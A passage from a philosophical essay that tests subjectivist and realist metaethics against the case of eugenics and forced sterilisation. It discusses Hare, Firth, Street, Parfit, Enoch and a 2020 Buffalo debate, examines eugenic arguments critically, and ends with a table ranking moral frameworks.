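In an online discussion of Buchanan's article at the University at Buffalo in 2020, Phil Reed objected that it shows only that eugenics was *compatible* with a belief in rights. He thought the argument for overriding rights to avert a catastrophe was utilitarian anyway. He also asked whether eugenicists really believed in the catastrophe or used it as an excuse. If it was only an excuse, correcting the belief would not change their position. Some eugenicists began to emphasise the cost of care once genetics had undermined their hopes of improving the gene pool, which suggests that their support for sterilisation did not depend on the genetics.

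Another participant, signing as David H, pointed out that the best science of the day had not clearly refuted some of these beliefs. A eugenicist could therefore have been wrong without being careless. Stephen Kershnar complained that Buchanan gives no evidence that better institutions would have prevented the errors. He added that someone would have to decide which ideas were dangerous enough to need extra checking, and that people with different politics would choose different ones.

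Kershnar is right that values affect what people choose to check, but some safeguards don't require a list of dangerous ideas. A lawyer who had called Carrie Buck's teachers as witnesses would have exposed Virginia's errors, whatever his opinion of eugenics.

Buchanan (2025), in *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs*, argues that people can also be blameworthy for false beliefs, and that organisations can be blameworthy for creating conditions in which such beliefs spread. He thinks this can reduce or cancel the blame on the people they misled. A subjectivist can accept these claims if she disapproves of carelessness with the truth, as most people do.

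### Exempting one's own family

Harry Laughlin, whose model sterilisation law listed epileptics among the "socially inadequate", later developed epilepsy himself. He could have argued that his seizures began in adulthood and were probably not hereditary, but that would have meant asking for the careful individual inquiry that many patients never received. A critic can ask any eugenicist whether he would accept the same test, the same quality of evidence and the same operation for his daughter.

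An inconsistent person can become consistent by changing either of his conflicting judgements. Laughlin could have given up his law or volunteered for surgery. So this criticism works only if the eugenicist is more attached to his family's freedom than to his principle. Most people are, which is why the criticism is so effective.

Eugenicists can also argue from consistency. In the Buffalo discussion, Kershnar defended sterilising people with severe cognitive disabilities. He argued that since society already prevents them from consenting to contracts and organ donation, it may also prevent them from reproducing, by the least restrictive means. David H replied that adolescents just past puberty are also unready to be parents, and presumably Kershnar would not sterilise them even if the operation were reversible. Kershnar answered that he did favour temporary contraception for teenagers who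 were likely to get pregnant, if they consented.

That condition doesn't fit his argument well, because he requires a teenager's consent to an injection that wears off but not a disabled woman's consent to permanent surgery. He could reply that only the teenager can consent. But the ban on taking a kidney from people who cannot consent protects them from surgery that would not benefit them. Applied consistently, that rule would forbid sterilising the woman unless the operation benefited her. Kershnar argued that it often would, because it would spare her an unwanted pregnancy. If so, her interests justify the operation, and any risk that her children would be disabled is irrelevant.

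Critics of eugenics may have inconsistencies of their own. Buchanan has elsewhere tied moral status to a threshold of mental ability. David H asked how someone with that view could oppose sterilising people below the threshold while accepting neutering for animals with similar abilities. A critic could answer by protecting animals better or by basing human rights on something other than mental ability. But she would also be consistent if she dropped her objection to sterilising the people, so consistency alone cannot determine which view she should take.

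### Taking the patient's place

R. M. Hare tried to derive a stricter test from the meaning of "ought". He thought that anyone who says a person ought to do something is prescribing it for every relevantly similar case, including cases in which the speaker is on the receiving end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he has to accept that C ought to imprison B. Even if B owed nothing, he would have to accept that he should go to prison if he were ever in A's situation.

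For a eugenic policy, the test has four steps:

1. The official says, "I ought to have this woman sterilised against her will."
2. He is then committed to a principle, such as "Officials ought to sterilise anyone in her condition."
3. The principle implies, "Let them sterilise me if I am ever in her position."
4. He has to ask whether he can sincerely accept that.

To put himself in the position of a woman facing forced sterilisation, the eugenicist has to imagine having her wishes. An official with four children might say he wouldn't mind a vasectomy, but he would be imagining her operation with his own wishes. Holmes seems to have failed this test, since he thought patients often did not feel that sterilisation was a sacrifice.

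Hare later argued that a person who takes everyone's place in turn has to give equal weight to equally strong preferences. This leads to preference utilitarianism, which has the usual utilitarian weakness of protecting the patient only if the preferences against the operation outweigh those for it. Suppose her wish to avoid the operation has a strength of 100, and 5,000 taxpayers each want the savings with a strength of 0.03. Their wishes add up to 150, so an official who imagined all 5,001 positions correctly would have to approve the operation.

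Hare also did not settle which preferences count. Some people have strong wishes about matters that will never affect them, such as what their neighbours eat. A racial hygienist's wish that certain strangers have no children may be one of these. If such wishes count, those of enough bigots could outweigh any patient's, whereas counting only people's wishes about their own experiences would exclude much of the support for racial eugenics. The meaning of "ought" does not seem to settle which rule is right.

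### What would survive full information?

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences. He has no personal stake or favourites, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth considered his theory objectivist, but a subjectivist can borrow the method by asking which of a person's *own* attitudes would survive if that person had the observer's knowledge, imagination, impartiality and consistency.

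Later writers applied this idea to desires. Richard Brandt suggested that people should repeatedly bring the relevant facts vividly to mind, and that a desire is irrational if doing so would make it fade. Peter Railton held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want in his actual situation.

Some eugenic attitudes would probably fade quickly with better information. A doctor who wants to prevent births because he thinks disabled people are miserable is relying on a prediction that doctors often get wrong. Contempt is harder to change, but Priddy might have lost his if he had known what it was like to be one of the young women he placed as servants. Information can also change a critic's mind. Someone who opposed all compulsion might accept compulsory embryo tests after spending a month with a child dying of Tay-Sachs disease.

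Brandt objected that two ideal observers might disagree, because people with different upbringings can react differently to the same facts. Real people may also not be motivated by what an ideal observer would approve of. *What's Special about Humeanism* makes this point about the theory that people have reason to do whatever everyone would approve of from some hypothetical standpoint. For example, Priddy could agree that a wiser version of himself would disapprove of his actions without caring about that.

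A person whose basic values change is a harder case. Hopster discusses a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism. On Street's view, his racism was a mistake at the time only if the values he then held, combined with the facts, gave him a reason to reject it. Hopster says the man may well have had such a reason without being aware of it. If he had none, Hopster suggests, a defender of Street's view could say that the man is confused when he criticises his former self, or that the example is incoherent. That reply is too quick, because a retired eugenicist can judge what he did by the values he has now without supposing that his younger self could have been argued out of it.

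### The eugenicist who passes

Suppose a doctor has his facts right and applies his rule to everyone, so he would let a court sterilise him and his children if it found them unfit. He knows exactly how his patients grieve, and after years of reflection he still thinks the quality of the race matters more.

A consistent eugenicist resembles the fanatic in Hare's early work. *R.M. Hare (1919-2002)* (Benn, 2002) gives the example of a sincere Nazi who accepts that he should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. *Toleration and Fanaticism* (Hare, 1963) distinguishes ideals from interests and considers what a liberal can say to a fascist who tramples on people's interests for the sake of an ideal. Hare accepted at the time that a fanatic who also disregarded his own interests could escape the argument.

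Hare later tried to close this gap by treating an ideal as one more preference. If the doctor sterilises ten people who each object with a strength of 100, his ideal would need a strength of more than 1,000 to outweigh them. Hare thought a preference that strong was possible but improbable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers doubted that merely making universal moral judgements could commit anyone to such a specific theory. Hare also accepted that people can avoid the constraints of morality by refusing to make moral judgements, so the doctor could operate without claiming that he *ought* to.

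Street calls people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". *Moral lottery* (2011) mentions her examples, which include a person devoted to counting blades of grass and a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture if his values and beliefs fit together perfectly. She adds that anyone who imagined such a being accurately would find him "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being".

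That is less reassuring about the doctor. His values don't make him seem like an alien. He cares about health, talent and the future of his people, as many others do, and differs from them mainly in what he would sacrifice for these things. Still, perfect coherence is very rare, so there may never have been a eugenicist quite like him.

Kantians deny that a consistent eugenicist is possible. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. If she is right, the doctor contradicts himself whenever he overrules a patient. Her step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's is doubtful, because the doctor could value his power to choose simply because it is *his*.

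If Korsgaard's argument fails, a subjectivist can still condemn the doctor as cruel, since she need not share his reasons. She can hide his patients, testify against him, campaign to take away his licence, and vote for a constitutional ban on forced sterilisation, which would bind him whether or not he agreed with it. She can also sincerely say that he is wrong, because she is judging him by her own standard.

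The subjectivist cannot show the consistent eugenicist that he is making a mistake. He has no false belief or contradiction to correct, and he has already imagined what she would ask him to imagine.

### What realists think is missing

Dworkin thought realism more plausible than its rivals because only realism supports the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. Derek Parfit objected more broadly to Hare's account of the word "matters". Hare described a friend whom a novel had persuaded that nothing matters. He told the friend that people use "matters" to express concern, not to describe something that things do. Parfit objects in *Normativity* that, on this view, nothing can truly be described as mattering, and the only truth is that people care about some things. A patient's loss would matter to her and to the critic, but there would be no further fact that the doctor had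 missed.

Parfit later argued that if there are no objective truths about what people have reason to do, nothing matters. A subjectivist can answer that things matter only by mattering to someone, and that this does not make the patient's grief any smaller. Parfit would say that this answer changes the subject, because he was asking whether the doctor has a reason to care about that grief. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) collects replies from Street and other philosophers Parfit had criticised.

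The philosopher David Enoch argues that moral disagreements feel like disagreements about facts rather than differences in taste. Hopster reviews experiments that partly support him, in which researchers asked people whether at least one side in a moral dispute had to be mistaken. In one study, between 60 and 85 per cent of answers treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in this sense, but only 15 per cent did so for early abortion. People were also less likely to say that someone had to be mistaken if one side came from a very different culture or from another planet. Hopster concludes that most people are only partly objectivist. Many of them would probably still call the doctor mistaken, since he is not so remote from them, but this would only show how people think and would not prove them right.

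In his 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch gives another argument that threatens the subjectivist's right to resist. If two friends are spending an afternoon together and one wants to play tennis while the other wants to see a film, they should take turns or toss a coin, and neither should simply insist. If moral disputes were also conflicts between preferences, the critic and the doctor should compromise too, perhaps by sterilising half as many people. Since that is clearly wrong, Enoch concludes that moral disputes are about more than preferences.

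The subjectivist's best answer is that the duty to compromise is a moral rule, which she can accept for tennis and reject for surgery. The friends compromise because each has an equal claim to enjoy the afternoon. The doctor has no similar claim on his patient's body, and the patient, who has the most to lose, would have no say in the compromise. A realist may reply that the subjectivist's rule about when to compromise also depends only on her attitudes. This is true, but it gives her no reason to compromise.

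Realism also would not give the critic a better way to persuade the doctor. Suppose forced sterilisation is objectively wrong. The doctor has often been told that it is, and he doesn't believe it. Even if he came to believe it, he still might not be moved if he cared only about the race.

Street adds that realists cannot easily explain how they know that the doctor is the one who has missed the truth. She compares them to people with a lottery ticket, because there are countless coherent sets of values, and if only one matches an independent truth, anyone's chance of holding it seems tiny. *Moral lottery* replies that people assign equal odds to lottery tickets because they know how lotteries work, but they have no similar reason to treat every set of values as equally likely to be true. This seems right, but a realist has to rely on his own moral convictions to decide which values are more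 likely to be true, just as the doctor would rely on his.

None of this refutes realism. The doctor could be mistaken even if nobody could show him why, just as a defendant can be innocent even if no evidence would persuade the jury.

### Ranking the frameworks

The four kinds of criticism also apply to whole moral frameworks. The table ranks them from the most to the least likely to survive.

| Framework | What helps it | Where it is most vulnerable |
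|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | Needs few predictions, so new facts rarely overturn it | Consistency, if it denies rights to people who cannot claim them |
| Fairness | Asks people to consider every position in society | Consistency, if it leaves out people who cannot cooperate |
| Utilitarianism | Counts the official's family and the patient's equally | False beliefs, because its case for compulsion depends on forecasts |
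| Virtue | Requires attention to the person affected | Consistency, because it gives few definite answers to check |
| Perfectionism that ranks lives | Can be consistent if its defenders rank themselves too | False beliefs about who can achieve what |
| Race or state above the person | Can be consistent in the hands of a fanatic | All four, in nearly every actual case |

The top three are close, and a reasonable person might rank them differently. A utilitarian can consistently change her mind when the facts change, but she is more likely than a defender of rights to have sterilised someone because of a bad forecast. Defenders of rights must also imagine themselves in other people's positions, including that of a child who will die because the state respected her parents' choice.

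The order also depends on which attitudes a person starts from. Laura was mistaken about the tuna only because she cared about facts and imagination. Galton thought it "dangerous to yield far" to concern for innocent people, and someone who shares that view might regard a vivid picture of the patient's grief as a distraction. Hare's way of weighing preferences comes close to assuming utilitarianism, so we should expect it to favor utilitarians.

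Walden quotes Street's view that the content of a person's reasons depends on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". Someone who starts from sympathy might end up defending rights, while someone who starts from loyalty to the race might not, even if both know all the same facts and imagine the same lives. For the second person, the framework at the bottom of the table could withstand all four criticisms.

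Few people seem to start from the belief that the good of the race is reason enough for coercion. Even the Nazi government told the public how much patients' care cost and how many healthy families the same money could support. It would probably not have made this argument if it had expected most Germans to accept the good of the race as sufficient.
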